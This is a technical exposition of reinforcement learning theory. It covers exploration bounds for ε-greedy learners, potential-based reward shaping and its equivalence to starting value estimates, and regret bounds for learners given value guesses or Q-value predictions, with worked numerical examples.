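Dann and colleagues worked out α for different rewards in the same task. One example is a tree with T levels, in which the learner chooses between two branches at each level and must reach one particular leaf. This is like the lock with T − 1 choices in which every partial code is its own state.

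Suppose only the leaf gives a reward, and the current policy would choose wrongly at every point on the path. Only policies that reach the leaf are better than the current one, so the learner has to deviate T − 1 times in the same episode. The gain is 1 and c is (2/ε)^{T−1}. With T = 20 and ε = 0.01, 1/α² is about 5 × 10⁴³.

If each right choice on the path gives a reward of 1/T instead, the policy can improve by changing a single choice. The gain is only 1/20, but c is about 2/ε = 200, so 1/α² is about 80,000. (The full bound also contains d, which can be in the millions for a tree this large, so these figures are more useful for comparing the rewards than for predicting the number of episodes.)

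Their other example is a grid with 13 steps per episode, just enough to reach the goal without a detour. With a reward only at the goal, 1/α² is 4(A/ε)¹³ for many suboptimal policies. Then they placed breadcrumbs every B steps along the shortest path, each a reward of 1/(2T) that the learner can collect once. Every suboptimal policy misses the goal or at least one crumb, and can reach a missed one by changing at most B actions. 1/α² is then at most about 4T²(A/ε)^B, so T is no longer in the exponent. With four moves, ε = 0.1 and a crumb every two steps, 1/α² falls from about 2.7 × 10²¹ to at most 1.1 million.

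Intermediate rewards that lead away from the goal don't help the agent reach it. A policy that misses some of them still improves quickly, but once it has collected them all, only policies that reach the goal are better, and α is as small as it would be without the intermediate rewards. A dense reward removes the exponent only if every suboptimal policy has a better one a few changes away.

Liu and Brunskill showed that random exploration covers grids in polynomial time, but a sparse reward is exponentially hard in this grid because the episodes are short. In their setting the learner keeps walking until it has seen everything, while here it starts again after 13 steps and has to make every move correctly to reach the goal in time. Fixed short episodes can therefore turn an easy grid into something close to the chain.

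The distance between crumbs also affects regret. With a larger ε, the learner finds the next crumb sooner but loses more reward to random moves. With the best ε for the number of episodes K, the regret bound grows as K^{B/(B+1)}. With a crumb every two steps (B = 2), halving the bound on average loss per episode takes 8 times as many episodes. Without helpful rewards, the worst-case bound grows as K^{(T+1)/(T+2)}, and halving the average takes 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as many episodes when T = 13. For a learner with regret proportional to √K, it takes 4 times as many.

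### An objection from benchmark tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues consider the bounds based on α impractical and often vacuous. In their example, a learner that keeps going left earns a reward of 1 at each of T steps, for a total of T, while a policy that always goes right earns T − 1. The task is easy because a learner that compares immediate rewards at each step finds the optimal policy within T²A steps, which is 800 when T = 20 and there are A = 2 actions.

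But the theorem has to cover every policy the learner might prefer at some point, including the one that always goes right. The only better policy goes left at every step, so c is at least A^T and the bound grows at least as fast, to more than a million episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the same thing happens whenever a task contains distracting rewards, however distant they are. An ε-greedy learner that settled on going right would take exponentially long to leave. But the same bound applies to learners that would never settle there, and for them it is too pessimistic.

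They also know of no easy way to compute α for an arbitrary task, so they left it out of their experiments comparing other bounds with the performance of real learners. The claim that α is often vacuous on benchmarks is therefore supported by this example and the argument around it, not by measurements.

### Shaping and the starting estimates

In the tabular case, α depends on the reward only through the returns of policies. Potential-based shaping whose potential is zero at the start and end of an episode doesn't change any return, so it doesn't change α. Judged by α, such shaping should have no effect on an ε-greedy learner, but practitioners often find that it helps.

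Dann and colleagues added a potential to the tree with a reward only at the leaf. The learner now gets +1 for a correct first choice and −1 if it later leaves the path. Every policy has the same return as before, and 1/α² is still exponential in T, but choosing the highest immediate reward at each step is now optimal.

If all estimates start at 0, an ε-greedy learner needs only on the order of T/ε episodes. It soon finds that the first right choice gives 1. After that, each wrong choice on the path gives −1, while the estimate for the untried right choice is still 0, so the learner switches to it. If all estimates start at −1, a wrong choice gives −1, the same as the estimate for the untried right choice, so the learner has to guess the rest of the path. This takes on the order of 2^{T−2} episodes, or about 260,000 for T = 20.

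A starting estimate of 0 is optimistic under the shaped reward, which penalizes leaving the path by 1. It is pessimistic under the original reward, where the right choices are worth 1, and a learner that starts with zero estimates takes exponentially long. Dann and colleagues conclude that the gain from shaping in this example comes from the starting estimates, not from ε-greedy exploration. To separate the two effects, they made no assumptions about starting estimates in their theorem.

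## A potential as a starting estimate of value

In the tree of Dann and colleagues, the gain from shaping depended on the starting estimates. Wiewiora explained why in 2003 by proving that, for a learner that keeps a table of Q-values, shaping the reward with a potential has the same effect as adding the potential to the starting estimates.

### One update, two learners

Suppose two Q-learners experience the same steps. The first receives the shaped reward r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second receives only r, but its estimates start higher by the potential of each state, so Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s). After a step from s to s′, each learner moves its estimate by a fraction η of its error, the difference between the update's target and the current estimate. The two errors are

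$$\delta = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a),$$

$$\delta' = r + \gamma\max_b\left[Q(s',b)+\Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\right].$$

Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, so it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two errors equal. Both estimates therefore change by the same amount and still differ by Φ(s), so the same argument applies to the next step.

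For example, in Murphy's column of cells with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, a designer guesses a value of 0.5 for the middle cell and 0.8 for the cell below it. Both learners move down from the middle cell and get no reward from the environment.

| | Learner with shaped reward | Learner with raised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for moving down | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best estimate in the cell below | 0 | 0.8 |
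| Reward for the step | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0 |
| Target | 0.22 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Error | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| New estimate | 0.11 | 0.61 |

The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual selection rules, including ε-greedy. These rules depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state, and adding Φ(s) to every estimate leaves the differences unchanged. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, because the theorem compares learners on the same sequence of experience. With a table, this is less restrictive than it sounds, because the matching action probabilities make both learners equally likely to generate any given sequence.

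A potential raises the estimates of all actions in a state equally, so it can't help the learner choose on its first visit. The learner first has to try an action and see the potential of the next state.

### Where the equivalence stops

Wiewiora proved the equivalence for Q-learning with a table and noted that it extends to similar algorithms. It may not hold if a designer trains a neural network to output Φ before learning starts, because later updates may erase this initial estimate, while the shaping reward is added at every step. The equivalence does hold if the designer adds Φ to the network's output as a term that training can't change. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the equivalence also fails for potentials that change during learning, although the optimal policies stay the same.

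Policy-gradient methods don't need Q-values to choose actions. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a potential acts as a baseline for these methods. A baseline is a number that depends only on the state, and the algorithm subtracts it from the return. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged but can make estimates of it less noisy. The researchers conclude that a potential close to the true values should save samples.

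The sparse lock shows a limit to this. The expected gradient there is 2⁻²¹ per position with or without shaping. A baseline reduces noise when it is close to the current policy's return, which is almost zero for random play, but V* is 1 in every state on the right path. With Φ = V*, nearly every return sampled from these states changes from 0 to −1, whether the learner's choice was right or wrong. This adds noise but no information about the code. Methods such as PPO that also estimate values from short stretches of experience can still benefit, as the agents in the lava experiment did.

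### Gains with and without exploration

A potential affects a table-based learner only through the learner's starting value estimates. These influence which actions the learner tries and how many updates it needs to correct the estimates.

The second effect needs no exploration. Value iteration computes V* for a known task by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to all states, and each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Canonaco and colleagues point out that a potential close to V* reduces the initial error, so fewer sweeps are needed to guarantee the same accuracy. With γ = 0.99, cutting the initial error to a tenth saves about 229 sweeps.

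Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gain in an actual learner. Their task was Mountain Car, in which a weak car must swing back and forth in a valley to get up a hill, with a reward of −1 per step. The car acted at random throughout, so shaping could not change what it explored. Every five episodes, they tested the policy learned so far. In the first fifth of training, this policy took an average of 785 steps without shaping, 594 with a potential that rewards height, and 379 with one that rewards being further to the right. By the last fifth, the height potential made little difference, with 182 steps compared with 185 without shaping. The rightward potential led to 290 steps, probably because the car has to move away from the goal first. Each figure is averaged over 1,000 runs, so the differences are unlikely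 to be chance.

Random play doesn't explore the lock well enough to learn from, unlike random driving in the valley. Even with Φ = V*, a learner that always plays at random gets the first 19 choices right only about once in 524,000 episodes, so it learns almost nothing about the last one. To help in tasks like this, a potential has to change which actions the learner tries.

### V* as the potential

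Ng and colleagues suggested using V* as the potential. The best action in every state then has a shaped Q-value of zero, and any other action's shaped Q-value is minus the amount by which its original Q-value falls short of the best action's. In the middle cell of Murphy's column, moving down earns a shaped reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and moving up earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, which is minus the action gap. The learner can therefore tell from the next reward which action is better. However, *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that a designer who knows V* has already solved the task.

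Even this potential can fail with the wrong starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V* as the potential on a 25×25 grid with a reward only at the goal. With all estimates starting at 1 or at −1, their Q-learner did not converge within 100,000 steps. At 1, it has to try every action, possibly several times, before any estimate falls to its true level. At −1, the first action it tries looks better than the rest even if it is a bad one. A start at 0 worked quickly, but the policy took much longer to become stable because untried actions tied with the best ones. A start slightly below 0 worked best. (The paper gives this value as 0.01, but the argument requires a negative number.)

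In practice, designers use approximations. In *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Grzes and Kudenko (2009) learned the potential while the agent learned the task. Canonaco and colleagues wrote simplified versions of three Atari games, solved them with value iteration, and used the results as potentials. In *Venture*, the player looks for treasure in rooms full of monsters, and the simplified game consisted only of finding the doors. The shaped learner beat every alternative by a wide margin in that game. In *Q\*Bert*, it needed about a quarter of the experience to match a network that learns from images, but that comparison also reflects a difference in input, since the shaped learner read the game's memory. In *Freeway*, where the simplified version was an empty road, shaping sped up learning, but the final score stayed below the image-based network's.

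### When standing still pays

Distance to the goal, with a minus sign, is a common choice of potential. If d is the distance, an agent that stays where it is earns

$$\gamma(-d) - (-d) = (1-\gamma)\,d,$$

which is positive whenever γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and the goal 25 steps away, standing still earns 0.25.

This would be harmless if the agent already knew that moving closer earns more. But if all estimates start at 0 and it happens to stand still first, that action looks better than any it hasn't tried, and an ε-greedy learner repeats it until a random move reveals something better. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this potential amounts to a starting estimate of −25 in a task where nothing is worth less than 0, and standing still looks good because discounting raises −25 to −24.75.

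Müller and Kudenko derive a general condition from the first update. If all estimates start at q, the target for the first action is its shaped reward plus γq, so the action's estimate rises only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)q. The shaped reward should exceed this threshold for steps towards the goal, but not for standing still or moving away.

Adding a constant to the potential can correct the signs of the shaping rewards. If C is added to the potential of every state that doesn't end the episode, the shaping reward for each step between such states changes by −(1 − γ)C. If the farthest state is 50 steps from the goal, C = 50 makes the potential 50 − d, and the shaping rewards at a distance of 25 change as follows.

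| Step | Φ = −d | Φ = 50 − d |
|---|---|---|
| One step closer | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| Standing still | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| One step away | −0.74 | −1.24 |

The order of the states by potential stays the same.

If every step also gives a reward r, the shift must cancel that too. Müller and Kudenko add r/(1 − γ) − q to a potential that already has the right signs. By the equivalence, the learner then starts from Φ plus the value of receiving r forever. With r = −1 and γ = 0.9, that value is −10, the same starting estimate that removed the optimism in the chain. Müller and Kudenko give up systematic exploration so that the potential can steer the learner.

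No constant works for every step if the potential can change by arbitrarily small amounts. When Φ is positive, an improvement smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ earns a negative reward. When Φ is negative, a loss smaller than |Φ(s)|(1 − γ)/γ earns a positive one, though the paper prints this second inequality the wrong way round. For example, if a potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 200 steps, each step adds 0.005. With γ = 0.99, the agent then gets a negative reward for each step in the right direction from about halfway. Müller and Kudenko use 32^Φ instead, which raises the smallest potentials least. An improvement then has to exceed about 0.003 to earn a positive reward, wherever the agent is.

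### Testing the shift

They tested this with Q-learning on a grid, using a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. With a reward only at the goal, they tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1, each with several shifts. Only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

With a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift again worked best, but each of the five runs either converged quickly or failed entirely. The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, so the shift doesn't apply there. With γ = 0.95 and estimates starting at 0, the shift is −20, which adds 20 to the reward for any step that ends the episode. This includes steps on which time runs out, and some agents learned to return to where that had happened.

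The other two tests used DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 for every step. Shaping by the pole's angle helped when the shift lowered the step reward or left it unchanged, but the agent learned almost nothing when the shift raised it. In Mountain Car, with a potential based on speed, the best shift added 1 per step, which cancelled the step reward of −1. Adding nothing also worked, and the other shifts failed. The results support the direction of the shift given by the formula, but the analysis covers only the first update in each state, and training changes a network's estimates for states the agent has not yet visited.

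### The end of an episode

The grid agents that sought out the time limit had a potential of zero at the end, as the guarantee requires. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) shows what can happen when the final potential is not zero. The example has two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the final state with no reward whenever γ > 10/99, or about 0.1.

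Grześ earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step. This only moves the problem back one step, because the potential of the second-to-last state no longer cancels. A state needs a potential of zero only in episodes that end there, and can keep its usual potential in all others.

Canonaco and colleagues asked instead how much harm the leftover term does. If a task's only reward is at the goal, shaping preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within the time limit T. The theorem doesn't compare them with policies that miss it. For general tasks with rewards between 0 and r_max and potentials between 0 and Φ_max, the best policy stays best if

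$$T > \log_\gamma \frac{V^{\text{best}} - V^{\text{second}}}{\Phi_{\max} + r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)},$$

where the numerator is the difference in value between the best and second-best policies without a time limit. The leftover potential and the rewards the agent misses after step T both shrink like γ^T, so they eventually become smaller than this difference. With γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.01, and rewards and potentials of at most 1, T has to be at least 918. The second-best policy may differ from the best only in one rarely visited state, and then the difference is much smaller and the required T much longer.

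### Admissible potentials and R-MAX

*Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) adapts shaping to learners that build a model of the task, such as R-MAX. It requires the potential to be admissible, meaning that Φ(s) is at least V*(s) in every state. In a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ^(d−1) is admissible, where d is the number of moves to the goal without walls, because walls can only lengthen the path.

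Suppose R-MAX values untried actions in a state at Φ(s) instead of the highest possible value. If Φ is admissible, the learner still never underrates an untried action, so the argument behind its guarantee holds. But it can ignore states whose potential is lower than what it can already get elsewhere. In the sparse lock with Φ = V*, it values untried choices at 1 on the right path and 0 after a mistake. It never seeks out states on the wrong path, so it fails at most 20 times, once per position, while the general limit is 78 episodes. How much an admissible potential saves in general depends on how close it is to V*.

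An inadmissible potential can permanently prevent the learner from finding the best policy. If the potential gives an untried action a starting value of 0.5 when its true value is 1, and the learner already has a plan worth 0.6, the learner never tries the action.

Grześ disputes that admissibility is necessary, and attributes the requirement to an error in the earlier derivation. The learner's plan stops at an untried region, as it does at the end of an episode, so the potential there doesn't cancel. If R-MAX keeps the highest possible value for untried regions and adds the potential to it, the learner stays optimistic as long as the potential there is not negative. Potentials in known states can be anything, except that they must be zero where the task ends. This condition is much easier to meet, since a rough ranking of unexplored states is enough. However, the added potential can only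 make untried actions look better than they do in ordinary R-MAX. The learner can therefore visit promising states first, but it can't rule out the others without trying them, which is possible when an admissible potential replaces the highest value.

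## Regret bounds when the potential is close to the true value

The closer an admissible potential is to V*, the more states R-MAX can skip. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much approximate knowledge of V* reduces the regret of UCBVI, which plans with a bonus for rarely tried actions.

The designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) of V*(s) for every state, and a number β of at least 1 such that

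$$V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s) \quad \text{in every state.}$$

The guess Ṽ may be lower than the true value V*, as long as βṼ is at least V*. This condition makes βṼ an admissible potential, in the terms used earlier. If a designer knows only that Ṽ lies between half of V* and V*, β has to be 2.

The analysis assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the learner knows the reward function and only has to learn where its actions lead, and that each state can occur at only one step of an episode. Adding the step number to the state makes any task meet the last condition, but this can multiply S by T.

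### UCBVI with a ceiling

UCBVI-Shaped changes UCBVI's planning in two ways. It uses the guess Ṽ to scale the bonus for trying an action, and it caps the value of each state at βṼ(s).

After n tries of an action, the simplest bonus in ordinary UCBVI is proportional to T/√n, because without further knowledge any state could be worth as much as T. The new bonus is roughly proportional to βṼ/√n, where Ṽ is the typical guess among the next states. If T = 100 and no state is worth more than 1, a bonus based on a perfect guess is 100 times smaller, so it shrinks to any given size after 1/10,000 as many tries.

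The ceiling limits how highly the learner can value an unexplored region. In ordinary UCBVI, states there keep values near T until the learner has tried their actions. With the ceiling, the learner can value a step into the region at no more than the step's reward, plus βṼ of the next state, plus a bonus that shrinks with every try.

With high probability, neither change makes the learner underestimate the optimal values. Capping an estimate at βṼ cannot push it below V*, because βṼ is at least V*. The changed bonus is still large enough because it only has to cover the error in the estimated average of V* over the next states. That error depends on how much V* varies among those states, and βṼ limits this variation.

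### States the learner can ignore

The highest value that the ceiling allows for an action is

$$u(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde V(s')\right].$$

Gupta and colleagues call an action Δ-pseudo-suboptimal if u(s, a), the upper bound on its value, is at least Δ below V*(s). Such an action must be suboptimal, because its value can't exceed u(s, a). Other suboptimal actions don't qualify, because the upper bound on the value of the states they lead to is too high.

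The learner's estimate for the best action never drops below V*(s), while its estimate for a pseudo-suboptimal action falls towards u(s, a) with every try. The learner therefore stops choosing the pseudo-suboptimal action after at most

$$\frac{8192\,(\beta\tilde V_{\max})^2\,\ln(2SAK/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

tries, where Ṽ_max is the largest guess and δ is the accepted probability of failure.

Let P be the set of states that the learner can reach only through a pseudo-suboptimal action. The boundary B consists of the pseudo-suboptimal actions in states outside P. Every episode that enters P must first take an action in B, so the number of such episodes is at most |B| times the limit above, however many states P contains.

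The main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − 6δ, the regret over K episodes is at most of order

$$T\beta\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{(S-|P|)\,AKL} \;+\; (\beta\tilde V_{\max})^2\sqrt{T|B|}\;L\,\min\left\{\frac{\sqrt{SA}}{\Delta},\; \frac{\beta\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{T|B|}}{\Delta^2}\right\},$$

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the regret from ordinary learning in the states outside P. It grows with √K.

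The second term is the regret from learning that the boundary actions are bad, and it grows only logarithmically with K. The last expression in the braces comes from multiplying the number of boundary actions, the number of tries each one needs and the loss per episode. The other expression gives a tighter bound when Δ is very small, but it depends on the total number of states. The full theorem has further terms that also grow only logarithmically with K, including one proportional to the square of the number of remaining states.

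P and B depend on Δ, and the theorem holds for whichever Δ gives the smallest bound. A smaller Δ makes more actions pseudo-suboptimal, so P grows, but the learner needs more tries to rule them out. If nothing can be ruled out using the guess, both sets are empty and only the regret from ordinary learning remains.

### A maze that starts in the middle

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the idea with a maze in which the agent starts in the middle and the goal lies on one side. A learner without a guess at the true value has to explore nearly the whole maze, while one with a good guess can skip the half away from the goal.

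In one example, a corridor has a goal 10 cells left of the start and a dead end 10 cells right of it. An episode has 20 steps, and once the agent reaches the goal, it stays there and earns 1 for every remaining step. With n steps left and the goal d cells away, V* is n − d, or zero if the goal is out of reach. The start therefore has value 20 − 10 = 10. A step left keeps this value, while a step right lowers it by 2 because the agent has one less step and is one cell farther from the goal.

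With an exact ceiling, the first step right is worth at most 8, compared with 10 for going left, so the learner can rule out stepping right with Δ = 2. All ten cells on the right then belong to P.

Suppose the ceiling is 1.5 times V* in every state. The first step to the right leads to a state with a ceiling of 12, which is above 10, so the learner can't rule out that step. After three steps to the right, the agent's state is worth 4. A fourth step leads to a state with a ceiling of 1.5 × 2 = 3, so the learner can rule out the fourth step with Δ = 1. The table counts each combination of a cell and a step number as a state, as the theorem requires, and the agent can reach 190 of these states.

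| Ceiling | Δ | Steps to the right before the learner can rule out another | States outside P |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 1.5 V* | 1 | 3 | 56 |
| 1.9 V* | 0.2 | 3 | 56 |
| 1.9 V* | 2 | 4 | 70 |

The last two rows compare two values of Δ. With Δ = 0.2, the learner needs up to 100 times as many tries per boundary action as with Δ = 2, in return for 14 fewer states. The smaller Δ is worthwhile only if K is very large.

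The bound's first term depends on the square root of the number of states, so dropping half of a maze lowers it by only about 29%. The reduction is large only if almost all of the maze is irrelevant. The first term also contains the factor βṼ_max, because the proof builds on an analysis of UCBVI whose bound scales with T² instead of the best possible T. The bound beats the T√(SAK) of the best learners without a guess only if the share of states that remain is less than 1/(βṼ_max)². In the corridor, that threshold is 1% even with an exact ceiling, but about 11% of the states remain.

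The constant 8192 is also large. Even with an exact ceiling, the guarantee allows the learner more than 200,000 tries of each boundary action in the corridor, before counting the logarithmic factor. The theorem therefore helps identify which states matter, but it doesn't predict how many episodes a small task takes.

### What the simulations found

Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on three small mazes with a reward only at the goal: an open 8×8 grid, a "single corridor" in a 10×10 grid with the agent starting at the far end, and a "double corridor" in a 10×20 grid with the agent starting in the middle. They multiplied V* in each state by a random factor to get the guess. They replaced the theorem's bonus with a simpler one and tuned its size.

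With β = 1.5 and β = 1.9, the version with both the scaled bonus and the ceiling had the lowest regret in all three mazes. The ceiling alone usually came second, ahead of the scaled bonus alone and ordinary UCBVI, so most of the gain seems to come from ruling out states.

The gain was much larger in the double corridor than in the single one. In the single corridor, all exploration leads the same way, so the ceiling has little to rule out. In the double corridor, ordinary UCBVI also explored the useless right-hand side.

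Poorer guesses did little harm in the open grid until they became very poor. They slowed learning considerably in the corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal and the agent can't avoid states with bad guesses.

The random factors may have violated the theorem's assumption. For β = 1.5, they could be as low as 0.5, which puts the ceiling at 0.75 times the true value. The runs therefore suggest that the method tolerates some violations, but they do not strictly test the theorem, and each result averages only three runs. Gupta and colleagues also added random noise to the guess. More noise made learning slower, but still faster than without a guess.

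A designer may not know β. Gupta and colleagues let the learner choose among several candidates, such as 1, 2 and 4, and favour those that have led to higher returns. In the simulations this worked about as well as knowing β, except when β was large. The theoretical guarantee is weaker. If the right β gives a regret of C√K, choosing among N candidates gives a bound of C²√(NK). C contains the square root of the number of remaining states, so squaring it can cancel the reduction in regret from shaping.

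### The reward itself doesn't change

UCBVI-Shaped uses Ṽ in its exploration bonus and in the upper limit on its value estimates. It does not add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, so the theorem does not directly apply to ordinary shaping.

Adding a potential to the reward would do little for a learner like UCBVI, which recalculates all values from its learned model before each episode. The potentials cancel in that calculation too, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The potential could matter only through the limits on the estimates, such as the value of T that UCBVI gives to an untried action. UCBVI-Shaped uses the guess in these limits.

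The result doesn't apply to PPO or an ε-greedy learner with a shaped reward, because these have neither the bonus nor the ceiling. Gupta and colleagues set out to explain the work of practitioners who write dense rewards by hand, but those practitioners mostly use learners like these.

Gupta and colleagues compared their method, UCBVI-Shaped, with one that adds Ṽ to the reward. When Ṽ was a poor guess, the agent that received it as a reward got stuck, while UCBVI-Shaped reached the goal because its bonus shrinks with every visit. This comparison doesn't test potential-based shaping, which would add the discounted Ṽ of the next state minus the Ṽ of the current state.

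### Predicting the value of each action

A learner can't use a guess of each state's value to choose an action until it knows where the actions lead. Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, instead gave the learner a prediction Q̃(s, a) of Q*(s, a) for every action at every step. They wanted an algorithm that benefits from good predictions and still learns if the predictions are arbitrarily bad.

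The simplest case is a bandit, a task with one state and one choice per episode. With A = 100 actions and K = 1,000,000 episodes, the best possible regret without predictions is √(AK) = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

For the first λK episodes, where the user chooses λ between 0 and 1, Golowich and Moitra's learner explores without using the predictions. After that, it takes the action with the highest corrected prediction. To correct the predictions, the learner uses its own data to keep a range for each action that contains the true value with high probability. If a prediction lies outside its range, the learner uses the nearest end of the range instead.

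Suppose the best action is worth 0.9 and the learner's prediction for it is correct. Four other actions are worth 0.5 each, with predictions of 0.95. After n tries, the upper end of the range for one of these four is about 0.5 + 1/√n. This falls below 0.9 at the seventh try, so the learner stops trying each of them after a regret of about 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 per action. Actions with predictions below 0.9 add no regret after the exploration phase, even if their predictions are badly wrong.

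### Why the best action must not look worse than it is

A prediction that is too low for the best action does much more harm than a wrong prediction for an inferior action. Golowich and Moitra give an example with A actions in which the best action has reward 1 and all others have reward 1 − Δ, with Δ smaller than 1/A. Predicting 1 − Δ for every action is wrong only for the best action, but it gives no information about which action that is. Given enough episodes, any learner then has regret of at least order A/Δ on some such task, as if it had no predictions. If the only wrong prediction is instead for an inferior action, the regret falls to order 1/Δ. With 100 actions and Δ = 0.005, A/Δ is 20,000 and 1/Δ is 200.

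They therefore require that the predictions be a *distillation* of Q*. This means that in every state, at every step, the prediction for the best action is at least its true value:

$$\tilde Q(s, \pi^*(s)) \ge Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)),$$

where π*(s) is the best action. Predictions for the other actions can be anything.

The second ingredient is the *fooling set* F, which contains every inferior action whose prediction is at least V*(s) and every best action whose prediction is above V*(s). If the best action is worth 0.9, an inferior action worth 0.2 with a prediction of 0.7 isn't in F. In the bandit, only the inferior actions count, so F has four members in the example above.

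### Trading gain against protection

If the predictions are a distillation, the regret in the bandit is at most of order

$$\sqrt{|F|K} + \sqrt{\lambda AK}.$$

For arbitrary predictions, the regret is at most of order √(AK/λ). The second term in the first bound comes from the exploration phase. The table shows both bounds for 100 actions, a million episodes and |F| = 4.

| λ | Exploration episodes | Bound if the predictions are a distillation | Bound for arbitrary predictions |
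|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 5,200 | 32,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,300 | 316,000 |

With λ = 0.01, the learner explores for 10,000 episodes and tries each action about 100 times. Its range for an action then extends about 0.1 to either side. If the prediction for the best action is much too low, the learner raises it to the lower end of this range, which is within about 0.2 of the true value. A loss of order 0.1 in each of a million episodes gives the 100,000 in the table.

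Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the bound for good predictions by less than half and triples the bound for bad predictions. Each further reduction helps less because the four misleading actions still contribute 2,000 to the bound. A user who doubts the predictions has little reason to make λ very small.

### From one choice to many steps

In a task with many steps, prediction errors can add up along an episode, and the learner may know some states much better than others. Golowich and Moitra's algorithm, a variant of Q-learning, therefore ends exploration separately in each state. During exploration, the learner takes the action with the widest gap between its upper and lower limits, and drops any action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit. Once the remaining uncertainty in the state is small enough, it switches to the action with the highest prediction among those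 left. It also lowers predictions that turn out too high, using the rewards and the predictions in the next state.

Ignoring powers of T and logarithms, the two bounds have the same form as before, with S·A in place of A:

$$\sqrt{|F|K} + \sqrt{\lambda SAK} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{SAK/\lambda}.$$

F now counts triples of a state, an action and a step, so the number of states and actions affects the regret bound only through the exploration phase, which the user can shorten, and through the overrated actions.

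The ignored powers of T include a factor of T^5.5 in the terms with λ. This factor is about 14 million for T = 20, and Golowich and Moitra did not try to reduce it. The bounds show what the regret depends on as K grows, but they are vacuous for any realistic number of episodes.

Small errors can also make the bound uninformative. If the best action's prediction may be too low by ε, the bound gains a term of about 4εT³K, which grows linearly with the number of episodes K. With T = 20 and ε = 0.001, this term is about 32 per episode, more than the highest possible regret of 20. A designer can avoid the problem by adding ε to every prediction, although this may put more actions into the fooling set.

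λ can be hard to choose without knowing the task. In a second version, the user sets the largest acceptable regret if the predictions are bad, and the algorithm adjusts the length of the exploration phases accordingly. This limit must be at least the regret the algorithm would guarantee without predictions.

### What each result needs to know

UCBVI-Shaped needs a ceiling on values that is at least V* everywhere, and Golowich and Moitra's learner needs predictions that don't underestimate the best action's value. A designer can meet either condition by guessing high, but higher guesses let the learner rule out less.

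UCBVI-Shaped and Golowich and Moitra's learner behave differently if the condition fails. If the ceiling is too low on the best route, UCBVI-Shaped may permanently abandon that route, as R-MAX may with an inadmissible potential. A larger β fixes this, except in states where the guess is zero but the true value is not. Golowich and Moitra's learner has an exploration phase that gives it a guarantee for any predictions.

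On the other hand, errors in states the learner has no reason to visit make their bound worse. Suppose the guesses in the corridor are exact except in the cells more than one step to the right of the start, where they are far too high. UCBVI-Shaped still rules out the first step to the right, so the errors beyond it don't affect which states remain. In their bound, the fooling set includes every overrated action in those cells. Gupta and colleagues similarly say that earlier bounds for predictions can reduce the effective number of actions but not of states. That is too strong for the fooling set, which is empty if the predictions are exact, though the exploration phase does depend on the number of states.

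Both methods also require a table of states and a guess that exists before learning starts. The two papers suggest sources for the guess such as a simulator, a related task and, for Gupta and colleagues, the distance to the goal. Distance works well in the corridor, where a state's value is the number of steps left minus the distance to the goal. A straight-line distance is never longer than the real path, so using it gives a valid ceiling on the value with β = 1.

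Gupta and colleagues name using a guess of the true value that improves during training as future work. This is harder to analyse because the learner and its guidance change at the same time. Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of such methods and considers it unresolved how the speed of these changes relates to the stability of the learner.

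## How far ahead a learner must look to see an informative reward

A designer who can't guess the values of states in advance may still know that rewarding each finished stage of a task soon shows whether a choice was good. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) defines a measure of this, the reward horizon, as the number of steps a learner has to look ahead from a state to identify the best first action there. The reward horizon is 20 in the sparse lock and 1 in the dense lock.

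### The critical region and the reward horizon

Laud and DeJong study tasks that start in one fixed state and last at most T steps. The critical region is the set of states that the optimal policy can reach from the start. In a task without randomness, this policy always takes the same path, so the region has at most T states. In the lock, the region is the 20 states on the right path where the learner makes a choice. It still has 20 states in the version where every partial code is its own state and S is about a million.

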